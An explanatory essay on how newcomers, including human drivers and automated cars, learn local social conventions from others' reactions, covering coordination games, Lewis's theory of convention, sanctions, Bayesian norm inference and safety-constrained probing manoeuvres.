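# How agents learn social conventions from other agents' reactions

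## The newcomer's problem: several workable conventions and no way to deduce the local one

A social convention is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because others follow it, though another pattern would have served as well or nearly as well. The standard example is driving on the right in the United States, where driving on the left would work just as well if everyone switched. But no official document states how close to stand to a stranger in conversation, or who should call back when a phone call drops. A newcomer, meaning a person or machine that enters a group without knowing its conventions, has to infer them. Much of the evidence comes from reactions, meaning anything others do in response to the newcomer's behaviour, including nothing at all. Philosophers and economists have studied this problem for decades, and it is now a practical one for engineers. *Open Problems in Cooperative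 AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists local driving conventions among the things a self-driving car needs to understand to predict other road users.

A driver who has moved abroad is joining a busy motorway from a slip road for the first time. In some places, drivers on the main road take turns with merging cars. In others, they keep their priority and the merging driver waits for a gap. Traffic flows tolerably under either convention, but the driver doesn't know which one applies here and has a few seconds to decide.

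### The merge as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can describe this problem compactly. The players are the merging driver and the through driver, who is next in line on the main road. Each can go or hold back. The table lists the merging driver's payoff first. The numbers are illustrative. Going first is a little better than going second, a standstill is worth zero, and a collision is far worse than any other outcome.

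| | Through driver gives way | Through driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging driver goes** | 2, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Merging driver waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. This game has two pure equilibria, meaning ones in which neither driver chooses at random. In the first, the merging driver goes and the through driver gives way. The merging driver's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if they waited instead, and the through driver's would fall from 1 to −10 if they went. In the second, the merging driver waits and the through driver goes, and again neither would gain by switching alone. Countries where drivers take turns have settled on the first equilibrium whenever it is a merging car's turn, while countries where the main road keeps priority have settled on the second. A situation like this, with several stable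 outcomes in which each party does best by matching what the others expect, is called a coordination game.

Without a convention, the drivers can only guess. This case also has an equilibrium, called "mixed," in which each driver goes with some probability. Let *q* be the probability that the through driver goes. A merging driver who goes has an expected payoff of −10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 12*q*. One who waits has an expected payoff of *q*, because waiting yields 1 if the through driver goes and 0 otherwise. The two are equal when *q* = 2/13, or about 15%, and by the same arithmetic the merging driver also goes with probability 2/13. Both drivers then wait (11/13)² of the time, about 72%, and both go about 2% of the time. Only about one encounter in four ends with one car going and the other giving way. Each driver's expected payoff is 2/13, or about 0.15.

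Under a convention, even the driver who has to give way gets 1, more than six times as much. Which convention it is hardly matters, because a driver who spends half of these encounters on the slip road and half on the main road averages 1.5 under either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives a milder example with the same structure, in which two friends prefer different restaurants but would rather eat together than apart. If they guess independently, each gets 2/3 on average. If they follow a single coin toss that both can see, each averages 3/2. Turn-taking at a merge coordinates drivers as the coin coordinates the friends, and so does a traffic light at a crossing.

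People do not need a convention for every encounter of this sort. Pedestrians who meet on a pavement mostly improvise. Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone, in *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions*, suggest that strong norms appear only where improvising is too slow or too costly, and describe a laboratory game that tested the idea. Two players each steered towards one of two rewards, one larger than the other, and neither earned anything if both chose the same one. When the rewards were 1 and 2 cents and the players could watch each other and change course, they adjusted from moment to moment. When the larger reward rose to 4 cents, pairs who could watch each other formed more stable rules, such as alternating, than pairs who had to commit in advance. Merging drivers can also see each other and have far more at stake, so conventions are likely to form on motorways.

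### Why reasoning does not settle the matter

A newcomer can't deduce the local convention by reasoning about what the other driver is thinking. David Lewis worked through this kind of reasoning in *Convention* (1969), which set the terms for most later philosophy on the subject. The merging driver should go if the through driver will give way. The through driver will give way if they expect the merging driver to go, and will expect that if they believe the merging driver expects them to give way, and so on. Each step is sound, but whether the newcomer concludes that they should go or wait depends on whether they began by assuming that through drivers give way. Comparing the payoffs doesn't help either, because the two outcomes are mirror images of each other.

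Lewis concluded that this kind of reasoning needs some prior expectation about what people do, and that people form such expectations by dealing with one another. An explicit agreement would supply that expectation, but drivers cannot make one at motorway speed.

The newcomer also needs to be quite confident before going. If *p* is the probability that the through driver will give way, going is worth 2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) and waiting is worth 1 − *p*, so going is better only when *p* is above 11/13, about 85%. (Lewis gave examples in which the threshold moved from 50% to 90% as the payoffs changed.) A newcomer who is only fairly sure should therefore wait, which is the right move where the main road keeps priority but leaves both cars hesitating where drivers take turns.

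People coordinate better than chance because some options stand out. Guala's *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions* reports an experiment in which groups of three each chose Red or Blue on a screen, without talking, and earned money if all three matched. In the first round, 93 of 141 participants picked Red, although standard game theory gives the two colours equal chances. Red was on the left, where most people look first, which probably explains the preference. It became the convention about twice as often as Blue. Lewis, following the economist Thomas Schelling, called the quality of standing out salience. Salience helps people coordinate only if the same options stand out to all of them, and a newcomer cannot count on that. For example, someone who learned to drive where the main road always has priority may find that rule so obvious that no other comes to mind.

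*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which two agents often failed to coordinate when each had learned a different workable convention. The researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the US, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. When paired in simulated traffic, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenarios, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the researchers built the clash into the training, so the size of the gap can't be used to predict how current systems would perform. The models also had no chance to watch each other and adapt.

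### Precedent and mutual expectation

Lewis's own solution was precedent. Two people who met at a certain café last week, and want to meet again, will probably both go back there. Each expects the other to do what worked before and to expect the same in return. This holds whether they first met there by luck or by plan. Once a few cases have gone the same way, they form a regularity that people expect to continue, and each new case that fits it strengthens the expectation.

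His first definition, which follows from this, says that a convention is a regularity in how members of a population behave in a recurring coordination problem, where everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. His later version adds that there must be an alternative regularity that people would follow if the others did, and that all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. He also came to allow occasional exceptions. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), the account is still arguably the received view in philosophy.

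The merge fits Lewis's definition. He required that interests mostly coincide, and the drivers' payoffs never differ by more than 1 in any one outcome, while a collision leaves each of them at least 11 worse off than an orderly merge. He also required that neither driver would have been better off if the other alone had acted differently. The driver who gives way might have preferred to go first, but once they have given way, they want the other car to move.

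Lewis gives an example from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where for about a decade the telephone system cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents soon settled on a rule that the original caller would ring back while the other person waited. They could as easily have chosen the person called, or the older of the two, to ring back. He mentions that new residents were told the rule or learned it through experience.

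Another part of his account explains how experience could be enough. People can have seen different precedents, as long as those precedents agree. A motorist who has driven all over the United States and seen nearly everyone on the right can infer that an oncoming stranger has seen much the same, even if the two have never passed the same car. So a newcomer can rely on a fair sample of the group's recent behaviour without knowing its history.

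Asking the locals is not always reliable. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued, against Lewis, that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. His example was an isolated society whose members believe on religious grounds that theirs is the only possible language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this objection among the standard criticisms of Lewis. Similarly, drivers who have only ever seen one way of merging may not think to mention it.

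### Conventions, norms and laws

In Lewis's account, people conform because it suits them, given what everyone else is doing. Approval is not directly part of the account. A norm is a shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, backed by the reactions of others, and a convention may or may not also be a norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes two sorts of expectation, according to a review of her book *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Empirical expectations concern what other people will do, which can be enough to keep everyone on one side of the road. Normative expectations concern what other people think one ought to do and how they will respond if one doesn't.

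What people usually do can differ from what they are supposed to do. Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher and critic of Lewis, imagined a community that regularly takes tea at four, where an invitation for five would cause mild surprise but no offence. She also described social circles where people ought to send a thank-you note after a dinner party, although hardly anyone still does. A newcomer who only counted what people do would mistake tea at four for a requirement and fail to learn that they should send thank-you notes.

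Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one frustrates other people's reasonable expectations, and they are likely to respond with reproach or distrust. Gilbert replied that this tendency does not make approval part of what a convention is. The tendency may matter more than the definition in traffic, where, as Hawkins and colleagues note, people regard driving on the wrong side of the road as both reckless and uncoordinated.

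Conventions can also come from law. In *What is Law?*, Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast (2011) describe legal order, like social norms, as resting on a classification of behaviour as wrongful or not, but one whose content an identifiable body has deliberately chosen. Legal penalties can reinforce a convention without being the reason people follow it. Lewis observed that the highway patrol punishes people who drive on the left, but that he would switch to the left despite the patrol if everyone else did.

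Official guidance and shared opinion can also conflict. Several US state transport departments have encouraged the "zipper merge", in which drivers approaching a lane closure use both lanes to the end and then alternate. Newswise reports that drivers in the open lane often consider it rude to merge at the last moment. A newcomer who followed the departments' advice could still annoy the people in the queue.

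### Sanctions

Agents show that annoyance through sanctions, which are reactions that penalise a behaviour or signal disapproval, such as honking, refusing to yield or excluding someone from the group. Hadfield and Weingast asked how sanctions could keep order with no police and no court able to enforce a penalty. In their model, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers at price *P*, and can save the cost *c* of performing properly by cheating one of them. Buyers can punish the seller only by staying away for one period. If δ is the weight the seller gives to next period's profits, losing one customer costs δ(*P* − *c*) and losing both costs twice that.

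With a price of 10, a cost of 5.5 and a δ of 0.9, the seller saves 5.5 by cheating, but loses about 4 if only the cheated buyer boycotts and about 8 if both buyers do. The model assumes values in this range, where punishment deters cheating only if the buyer who was not cheated joins in. Both buyers must therefore classify the same delivery as wrongful. Because each has a private view of what counts as proper performance, they need a shared classification that everyone can consult. They also need a reason to bear the cost of punishing. In the model, they have one because if a buyer fails to join in, the others conclude that the whole arrangement has collapsed.

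Much the same is true on a slip road. One irritated driver matters little to someone who pushes in, but a whole line of drivers closing their gaps matters a lot, and the drivers will close their gaps only if they agree on what counts as pushing in.

A later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute applies the theory to AI agents. In the essay, punishment includes mockery, criticism and exclusion as well as material loss, and the important punishment comes from third parties. A driver who honks after being cut off may be defending a personal interest, so a honk from someone three cars back is better evidence of a shared rule. The essay also points out that a group's classification may be entirely implicit, so an outsider can discover it only by watching which behaviours people avoid or punish and by asking members what they allow. It calls the skill a newcomer needs normative competence,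 which is the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them and adjust later behaviour.

R. E. Shor had applied a similar idea to driving in 1964, in a short paper in the *Journal of Social Psychology*. At the time few researchers had looked at how drivers read each other's intentions without words. Shor argued that shared expectations grow out of the realities of driving and then make nonverbal communication possible. On this view, when a car edges towards the line, the driver behind can interpret the movement only if both drivers have the same idea of what usually follows. Shor gave examples of the confusion that results when they don't, and described how new drivers pick up the norms. The paper contains no measurements, but Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues have since studied such signals on real streets in *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture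 Use in the Boston Area*. Shor's new drivers are also acquiring their first set of expectations, whereas a driver who moves abroad already has one and may interpret a local driver's signal easily but wrongly.

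## What a single reaction tells the newcomer

Whenever a newcomer tries to merge, the through driver's reaction is evidence about the local convention. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision. For a convention *C* and a reaction *r*:

P(*C* | *r*) = P(*r* | *C*) × P(*C*) / P(*r*)

Here P(*C*) is the probability the newcomer gave the convention beforehand. P(*r* | *C*), the likelihood, is how often drivers react this way where the convention holds. P(*r*) is how often they react this way on average, across all the conventions the newcomer thinks possible. With only two candidate conventions, odds are easier to use. The newcomer multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods to get the new odds.

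Suppose, for illustration, that a through driver yields to a merging car with probability 0.8 where drivers take turns, and 0.3 where through traffic has priority. Neither probability is 0 or 1 because there are generous and selfish drivers everywhere. The newcomer starts out considering the two conventions equally likely. If the first driver yields, the odds on "take turns" rise to 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. If the next driver refuses, the newcomer multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.7, and the probability drops to 43%. A second refusal lowers it to about 18%. The final probability would be the same if the three reactions came in a different order.

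The newcomer can now also estimate the chance that the next driver will yield, which is 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 0.3, or about 39%. Even a newcomer who was certain that drivers take turns would put that chance at only 80%. In the merging game, going was the better choice only when the chance of a yield was above about 85%, so a newcomer who knows the convention still has to watch the particular car.

Multiplying the ratios this way assumes that the reactions are independent once the convention is fixed, so that one driver's refusal doesn't make the next driver's more likely. Cars travelling nose to tail often break this assumption, since the second driver may close up only because the first did. If the second driver always copies the first, the second refusal adds no evidence and the probability stays at 43%. If the second driver copies half the time, the probability drops to 35%. Heavy rain,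 a traffic jam or the newcomer's clumsy driving can also cause a run of refusals that looks like more evidence than it is.

### A cost or a message

A newcomer using Bayes' rule treats a refusal or a honk as evidence about a social rule. A newcomer could instead treat it as a penalty, and do less of whatever brings it on. The two approaches often lead to the same behaviour, but they can differ. Among drivers who respond only to the penalty, one who doesn't mind honks will ignore them, and one who does mind will still push in whenever nobody is close enough to object. A driver who has inferred the rule can follow it even when no one is there to react.

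In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues investigated which kind of learner people have in mind when they reward and punish. They formally modelled two kinds. The first maximises reward, and values an action by the feedback it earns now plus the discounted feedback it makes available later. The second treats feedback as a signal, and uses Bayes' rule to infer from the feedback so far which behaviour the teacher wants.

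Participants taught a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. If a teacher rewards every correct step, a dog that treats rewards as signals about what to do soon has all the information it needs. But a dog that maximises reward can earn more by walking back and forth along the path instead of entering the house. A teacher who expected this kind of dog would prevent this by rewarding only arrival at the house, or by punishing backward steps enough to cancel the gains.

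In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 separate steps, using a scale that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats. The feedback of 36 of them contained at least one loop that would give a dog a net reward for circling. In a later experiment, 180 people trained learning algorithms over ten simulated days. All the algorithms learned to stay on the path, but only the signal-readers reliably finished the task. People teaching reward-maximisers did not cut back the rewards that the algorithms were exploiting. Simulated teachers who rewarded only arrival and punished wrong turns could train every algorithm, so the task was possible. However, when a dog had performed perfectly for seven days, people's rewards shrank, and the main loop that the researchers tested no longer clearly gave a net reward.

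These experiments studied people who give feedback. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) studied how people receive it and found that people expect harmless but communicative punishments to work as well as harmful ones. Honking is one such punishment, since it does its target almost no material harm.

Traffic differs from dog training because other drivers are rarely trying to teach. Someone who closes a gap is usually protecting their place in the queue. The newcomer can still learn from the refusal, but can't assume that the driver meant it to be informative. Even deliberate teachers don't all use rewards in the same way. In the first experiment, 16 of the 39 participants tended to reward any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction. They seem to have been marking where the dog was allowed to be, not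 what it should do next. Likewise, a friendly wave may mean that a merge was acceptable without meaning that it was the usual way to merge.

### Why reactions are hard to read

Suppose the newcomer merges ahead of a through car and its driver honks. The driver may be objecting to the merge, the newcomer's speed, or a missing signal. The driver may also be in a bad mood, or honking may have some other meaning locally.

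The table shows how much each possibility matters. In the first row, drivers honk at such a merge with probability 0.3 where through traffic has priority and 0.03 where drivers take turns. Each of the other rows adds a reason to honk that applies under both conventions. If a driver has that reason with probability *b*, and would otherwise honk with probability *h*, the total probability of a honk is *b* + (1 − *b*)*h*. The newcomer starts by giving each convention a probability of 50%.

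| Reasons to honk | P(honk), through traffic has priority | P(honk), drivers take turns | Belief in priority after a honk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The merge only | 0.300 | 0.030 | 91% |
| The newcomer also failed to signal, and 30% of drivers honk at that | 0.510 | 0.321 | 61% |
| One driver in five is bad-tempered and honks at every merge | 0.440 | 0.224 | 66% |
| Half of drivers honk just to announce themselves | 0.650 | 0.515 | 56% |

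A newcomer who signals and matches the speed of traffic can rule out some of these explanations, but can't control other people's tempers.

Local meanings are a particular problem for someone who has moved abroad. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues*, sort honks into those that manage traffic, those that express emotion and those that are social, such as greetings and thanks. They describe honking as uncommon in most of the United States and Canada, where it mainly warns of danger, and very common in India, Thailand and Vietnam, where it serves all three purposes. According to their survey, two quick flashes of a car's lights mean thanks or yielding in Hungary, a warning in Italy, and an intention to overtake or change lanes in Germany. The survey relies partly on blogs and expert opinion, so its entries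 for individual countries are only rough guides.

The possibility that a reaction has a different local meaning can make it useless as evidence, not just weaker. For example, drivers in some places might honk to invite a car in, which would make honks ten times as common where people take turns. A newcomer who thinks this meaning and the angry one are equally likely learns nothing from a honk about whether people take turns, because the two readings cancel out exactly.

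Milder reactions are no easier to interpret. A driver who leaves a gap may be daydreaming. If three drivers in ten leave one regardless of the convention, a single yield raises the newcomer's belief to only 63%, instead of the 73% in the first example. Silence may mean approval or inattention. With the honking rates in the table's first row, silence after the merge lowers the belief that through traffic has priority from 50% to 42%. If only half of drivers notice the merge, silence lowers that belief only to 46%.

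### Judging the rule and the driver together

A newcomer who hears a honk has to judge the convention and the driver at the same time, and each judgement affects the other. Newcomers with different prior beliefs can therefore reason correctly from the same honk and reach different conclusions. Suppose again that one driver in five honks at every merge. After one honk, an undecided newcomer raises the probability that this driver honks at every merge from 20% to 60%. A newcomer who was already 90% sure that drivers take turns raises it to 81%, and still gives only an 18% chance that through traffic has priority. A newcomer who was already 90% sure that through traffic has priority raises it to 48%.

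Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, tested whether people draw this kind of joint inference when they see an authority punish someone. In their model, observers assume that the authority chooses a punishment *p* by adding up three considerations. Leaving out two scaling constants, the total is:

*U*(*p*) = α_target *U*_target(*p*) + α_justice *U*_justice(*p*) + α_self *U*_self(*p*)

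The first term covers the harm to the target, the second how well the punishment fits the wrongness of the act, and the third what the authority gains or loses. The weights α represent the authority's three motives: bias for or against the target, concern for justice, and selfishness. The authority usually picks the option with the highest total. Observers apply Bayes' rule to the choice they saw to revise their beliefs about all three motives and about the act.

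In the main experiment, 358 adults in the United States read stories about invented societies. In one, an authority catches someone "daxing" and takes away all, half or none of that person's "jats". When the story said that the authority cared about justice, participants rated the act about 1.3 points worse on a seven-point scale after a punishment than after no punishment. When the authority did not particularly care about justice, the difference was about 0.7. When the story had already made clear that the act was harmless, the difference was about 0.3, and participants lowered their opinion of the authority instead. An authority who ignored an act that participants believed was wrong seemed to them biased in the offender's favour. The researchers also tested their model on stories they had not used to fit it, and its predictions correlated at 0.93 with the changes in participants' judgments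 of wrongness.

A second experiment, with 535 people, varied the relationship between the authority and the target. When participants knew little about either the act or the authority, they learned more from punishment if the authority was the target's ally than if it was the target's competitor. So for a newcomer who is driving, a wince from a friendly local passenger is probably better evidence than a honk from a driver who has just lost a place.

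More sanctions don't always bring people into agreement. Radkani and colleagues showed several groups the same authority harshly punishing the same act four times. People who were at first unsure about the act but trusted the authority came to agree with those who already thought the act was wrong. People who at first believed the act was harmless still differed from the others by 2 points on whether it was wrong, and now also differed by about 1.7 points on whether the authority was just. A driver who arrives convinced that taking turns is the only decent way to merge could similarly conclude, after a month of being honked at, that the locals are rude.

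The experiments used stories about authorities rather than peers, and they measured only beliefs. Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022), in *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, observed behaviour in a three-player game with 883 participants in the UK. One player chose between a project that paid everyone £8 and one that paid £12 to two players, including the chooser, and £6 to the third. Before the choice, another player could impose a £2 fee on the two who would gain from the unequal project. The chooser would still earn more from the unequal project after the fee, so the fee could work only by conveying disapproval.

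In one version, the player who set the fee was also the one who stood to lose from the unequal project. Imposing a fee in this case made the selfish choice seem less shameful and led some people who would otherwise have chosen the equal project to switch to the unequal one. This happened significantly less often when the fee could benefit only a third person. The finding supports giving more weight to honks from third parties, and suggests that a self-interested honk can make a newcomer less willing to comply.

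### Other people's merges, and silence

Newcomers know exactly what they did in their own merges, so the reactions they get are comparatively easy to interpret. But they make only a few merges per journey, and they bear the consequences of any mistakes. Watching other people merge avoids that risk, and someone sitting in a slow queue can see dozens of attempts. However, it is harder to tell from a distance what a driver was honking at, and locals who know the convention give others little reason to honk. Combining these observations also makes sense only if all the drivers follow the same convention.

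Most acts, whether by the newcomer or someone else, draw no visible reaction. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) gives likelihoods that show how much evidence such cases provide. Let *s* be the probability that someone notices a violation and sanctions it, and let *u* be the probability of a punishment unrelated to any norm.

| | Someone punishes the act | No one does |
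|---|---|---|
| **The act would break the candidate norm** | *u* + (1 − *u*)*s* | (1 − *u*)(1 − *s*) |
| **The act would comply with it** | *u* | 1 − *u* |

If there is no norm, the bottom row applies to every act, so the observer divides the top row by the bottom row to find how an apparent violation changes the odds that the norm exists. When no one reacts, *u* cancels and the ratio is 1 − *s*.

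Suppose people sanction 5% of violations and punish 1% of all acts for unrelated reasons. When a newcomer sees an act that the norm would forbid, a sanction multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about six, while no reaction lowers them by about 5%. About 14 such acts without a reaction halve the odds, and about 35 cancel out one sanction. A newcomer could see that many merges on a busy slip road within minutes.

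Silence after a violation is much stronger evidence against a norm where people enforce norms reliably. In their experiments, Cranefield and colleagues set the chances of noticing a violation and of punishing it at 99% each. One unpunished violation then cuts the odds that the norm exists by a factor of about 50. Enforcement on real roads is surely less reliable, and a newcomer who overestimated it would be too quick to conclude that no norm exists.

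Silence is also better evidence about norms than about conventions. In Gilbert's example of tea at four, the lack of complaints about an invitation for five shows that four o'clock isn't compulsory, but it doesn't show that most people have tea at some other time.

### Scoring candidate norms

Cranefield and colleagues built these likelihoods into an algorithm for software agents that enter a group without knowing its norms. It represents possible behaviour as a network of states, and an agent's plan as a route through it. The candidate norms are simple rules about routes, such as "never visit this state" or "after this state, go straight to that one". The algorithm keeps a running tally of each candidate's odds relative to the hypothesis that there are no norms. It uses odds because several norms can hold at once, so their probabilities need not add up to 1.

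After each observation, the algorithm updates every score twice, once using the sanctions, or their absence, along the route and once using the choice of route. The second update assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal and the available plans. Suppose ten routes lead to the goal, and six of them comply with a candidate norm. If 99% of agents comply and choose at random among those six, while the rest choose among all ten, each compliant route has a probability of 0.99/6 + 0.01/10, or about 0.166, compared with 0.1 without the norm. Observing a compliant route therefore multiplies the odds of the norm by about 1.7, even if no one reacts. Observing a route that breaks the norm divides the odds by 100.

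The researchers tested the algorithm in a random network of 35 states, with seven norms in force. They measured precision, the share of the learner's own plans that obeyed the real norms, and recall, the share of permissible plans that the learner still allowed itself. When agents broke norms 1% of the time, precision was 65% and recall was 96% after 20 observations. When agents broke norms 30% of the time, the figures were 67% and 85%. Two earlier methods, one that learned only from sanctions and one that assumed nearly everyone complied, inferred so many false norms that they ruled out almost every permissible plan.

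Even so, the learner broke a real norm in about a third of its plans. The comparison also favoured the new method because the researchers wrote the norms in that method's format. The benefit of sanctions is not entirely clear either. In the results with more violations, adding sanctions improved precision but reduced recall, yet the researchers conclude that sanctions improved recall.

An observer can also learn norms without sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, designed agents that assume everyone follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests. These agents infer a norm when others seem to act against their interests, for example by leaving apples untouched on someone else's land. A driver who leaves a tempting gap unused provides similar evidence. The agents needed far less experience than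 methods that learn habits from sanctions by trial and error. But they also assume that everyone else already knows the norms, which would mislead them in a group with many newcomers.

The 2016 algorithm can score only the norms on a list drawn up in advance, which may not include the right one. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) removes this restriction. Its method builds candidate norms from a grammar that can generate infinitely many of them, and searches by repeatedly changing part of a candidate at random. It tends to keep changes that explain the observations better, and it treats simpler norms as more likely from the start. In a simulation of a robot arm moving coloured blocks, the method found the norm that the robot was following. The observer never moved a block itself, so it could learn only from the actions the robot happened to take.

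## Manoeuvres that test the local convention

A newcomer who merges only into large gaps may never find out whether other drivers would have yielded. If the gap is large enough, the driver behind keeps the same speed whether local drivers take turns or keep their priority. A cautious newcomer could therefore drive for months in a place where people take turns and still wait at the end of every slip road. The newcomer sometimes gets evidence without testing for it, as when a courteous driver brakes to open a gap, but can't control when that happens.

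Engineers have traditionally designed automated cars to behave in much this way. According to the 2018 article *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, such cars treat human-driven vehicles as moving obstacles, predict their paths and stay clear of them. This is physically safe, but it makes the cars defensive and hard for people to understand.

An agent can instead make a probing manoeuvre, an action it takes partly to see how others respond. On a slip road, the newcomer could indicate and edge towards the line while keeping enough room to move back. The through driver will probably either ease off or close the gap, and either reaction is evidence of the local convention. The move has to be reversible because the driver may well refuse to give way.

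### What a probe is worth

Planners usually measure uncertainty by its entropy. For a question with two possible answers, entropy is 1 bit when the answers are equally likely and falls to 0 as one of them becomes certain. If *b*(*C*) is the probability that the newcomer gives to convention *C*, the entropy is *H*(*b*) = −Σ *b*(*C*) log₂ *b*(*C*). A planner that values information chooses the action *a* that maximises:

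E[*R* | *a*] + λ × (*H*(*b*) − E[*H*(*b*′) | *a*])

*R* is the ordinary driving reward for progress, comfort and safety. The bracketed term is the expected fall in uncertainty, where *b*′ is the newcomer's belief after seeing the reaction. The weight λ is the reward for each bit of uncertainty removed.

Suppose again that drivers yield with probability 0.8 where they take turns and 0.3 where through traffic has priority, and that the newcomer starts out thinking the two conventions equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The through driver yields with probability 0.55, which leaves 0.85 bits, and refuses with probability 0.45, which leaves 0.76 bits. The weighted average is 0.81 bits, so one probe removes about 0.19 bits on average.

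The size of the move affects how much a probe reveals about the local convention. In the table, the second probe is so slight that half of drivers miss it and carry on. The third is so abrupt that nearly everyone has to brake, whatever the convention.

| Probe | P(yield), drivers take turns | P(yield), through traffic has priority | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear but gentle | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.19 bits |
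| Barely visible | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 bits |
| Abrupt | 0.98 | 0.95 | Less than 0.01 bits |

Now suppose the newcomer could safely merge behind the next car but is considering testing its driver first, purely to learn. Let λ be 1 in the units of the merging game, where going second is worth 1 and a collision −10. The gentle probe is then worth 0.19, so it is worth making if the delay reduces the payoff by 0.1 and there is no risk. Adding a 1% chance of a collision subtracts another 0.11, since a collision is 11 worse than going second, and the probe is no longer worthwhile. Even without any delay, the newcomer should accept a risk of at most about 1.7%. Real collisions are far worse than the −10 used here. If a collision were worth −10,000, the acceptable risk would be about one in 50,000.

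As newcomers become more certain, they can also expect to learn less from each probe. Someone who is already 90% sure that drivers take turns can expect only 0.07 bits from the gentle probe, which is no longer enough to justify the delay. At 99%, they can expect about 0.01 bits.

The right λ depends on how often the newcomer will use what it learns. Someone who has moved abroad for years will merge thousands more times, whereas a tourist returning a hire car will hardly merge again. An ideal planner would not need λ, because it would consider all those future merges and value information by how much it improved the decisions made in them. That takes too much computation for realistic driving, so designers use λ as an approximation.

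A probe can also be useful immediately. Even a newcomer who knows the convention can't be sure what the next driver will do, and seeing that driver slow down removes most of the doubt.

### A car that probes

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a planner of this kind for a simulated automated car. They weighted the driving reward instead of the information, which gives the same trade-off. The car tried to learn whether a human driver was attentive or distracted, so the hidden quantity was a fact about one person.

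The researchers first used recorded driving to estimate what people value on the road, such as keeping their speed, staying in lane and avoiding other cars. They modelled a distracted driver by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions. For each plan it considered, the car predicted how an attentive driver and a distracted driver would respond, assuming the driver knew the plan in advance. It then chose a plan that would distinguish the two types well without giving up too much driving reward. After each step, it updated the probability of each type with Bayes' rule and planned again.

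The planner generated three probes that the researchers had not programmed: nudging into the next lane, braking lightly in front of a following car and inching into an intersection. A passive version of the car, which only observed and avoided collisions, stayed where it was at the intersection, and its estimate of the driver remained uncertain.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a two-dimensional simulator with the car, either paying attention or playing a game on a phone. Across the probing and passive versions, the car's average estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing gave significantly more accurate estimates than passive watching for both kinds of driver. When a probe went badly, the car retreated, returning to its own lane if a distracted driver failed to react and backing out of the intersection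 to make room.

The study was small and its contrast was easy, since people drive very differently when playing a phone game than when concentrating. Sadigh and colleagues assumed that a driver's state stays the same throughout, but acknowledged that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive. They had not tested whether people would accept such probing, and they left safe exploration to later work.

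### Safer probing

Several later planners address safety, so far in simulation. In one example from *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), the car approached a human-driven vehicle along the centre of the road, which revealed more about the driver and kept an escape route open. When the simulated driver's hidden state changed after six seconds, the car swerved right and avoided a crash. Planners that ignored what they could learn from their own actions all collided. *DualShield* (2026) uses the same mathematical measure of danger to guide the search for a plan and to block unsafe moves.

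Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, made both the incentive to probe and the safety margin depend on how much the car knows. They define clarity as 1/(1 + *P*), where *P* is the variance of the car's estimate of the other driver's character, such as how aggressive they are. Clarity approaches 1 as *P* falls towards 0. The planner pays a penalty proportional to 1 minus clarity, so the incentive to probe fades as the car learns, without a separate rule for when to stop.

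The required margin is *h* + κ*P*, where *h* is the normal margin and κ is a constant. The planner compares this with the average margin in the worst 5% of predicted outcomes, so a car that knows little about the other driver has to leave more room while probing. However, the planner can breach this limit by accepting a penalty.

In 500 simulated merges, this planner succeeded 94.6% of the time and collided 1.2% of the time. Four competing planners succeeded in 85.6% to 92.6% of merges and collided in 1.4% to 3.2%. Compared with the best of them, that is ten more successes and one fewer collision. The researchers also ran reduced versions of their planner in merging and intersection scenarios:

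| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
| Fixed safety margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Probes without an adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
| Full planner | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

The version with a fixed margin had the fewest collisions but was the slowest. Probing without the adaptive margin led to four times as many collisions. The full planner avoided most of those extra collisions and was much faster, but its collision rate of near 1% would still be unacceptable on a real road. It also took about 0.3 seconds to compute a plan in the merging test, where the simulation advanced in 0.1-second steps.

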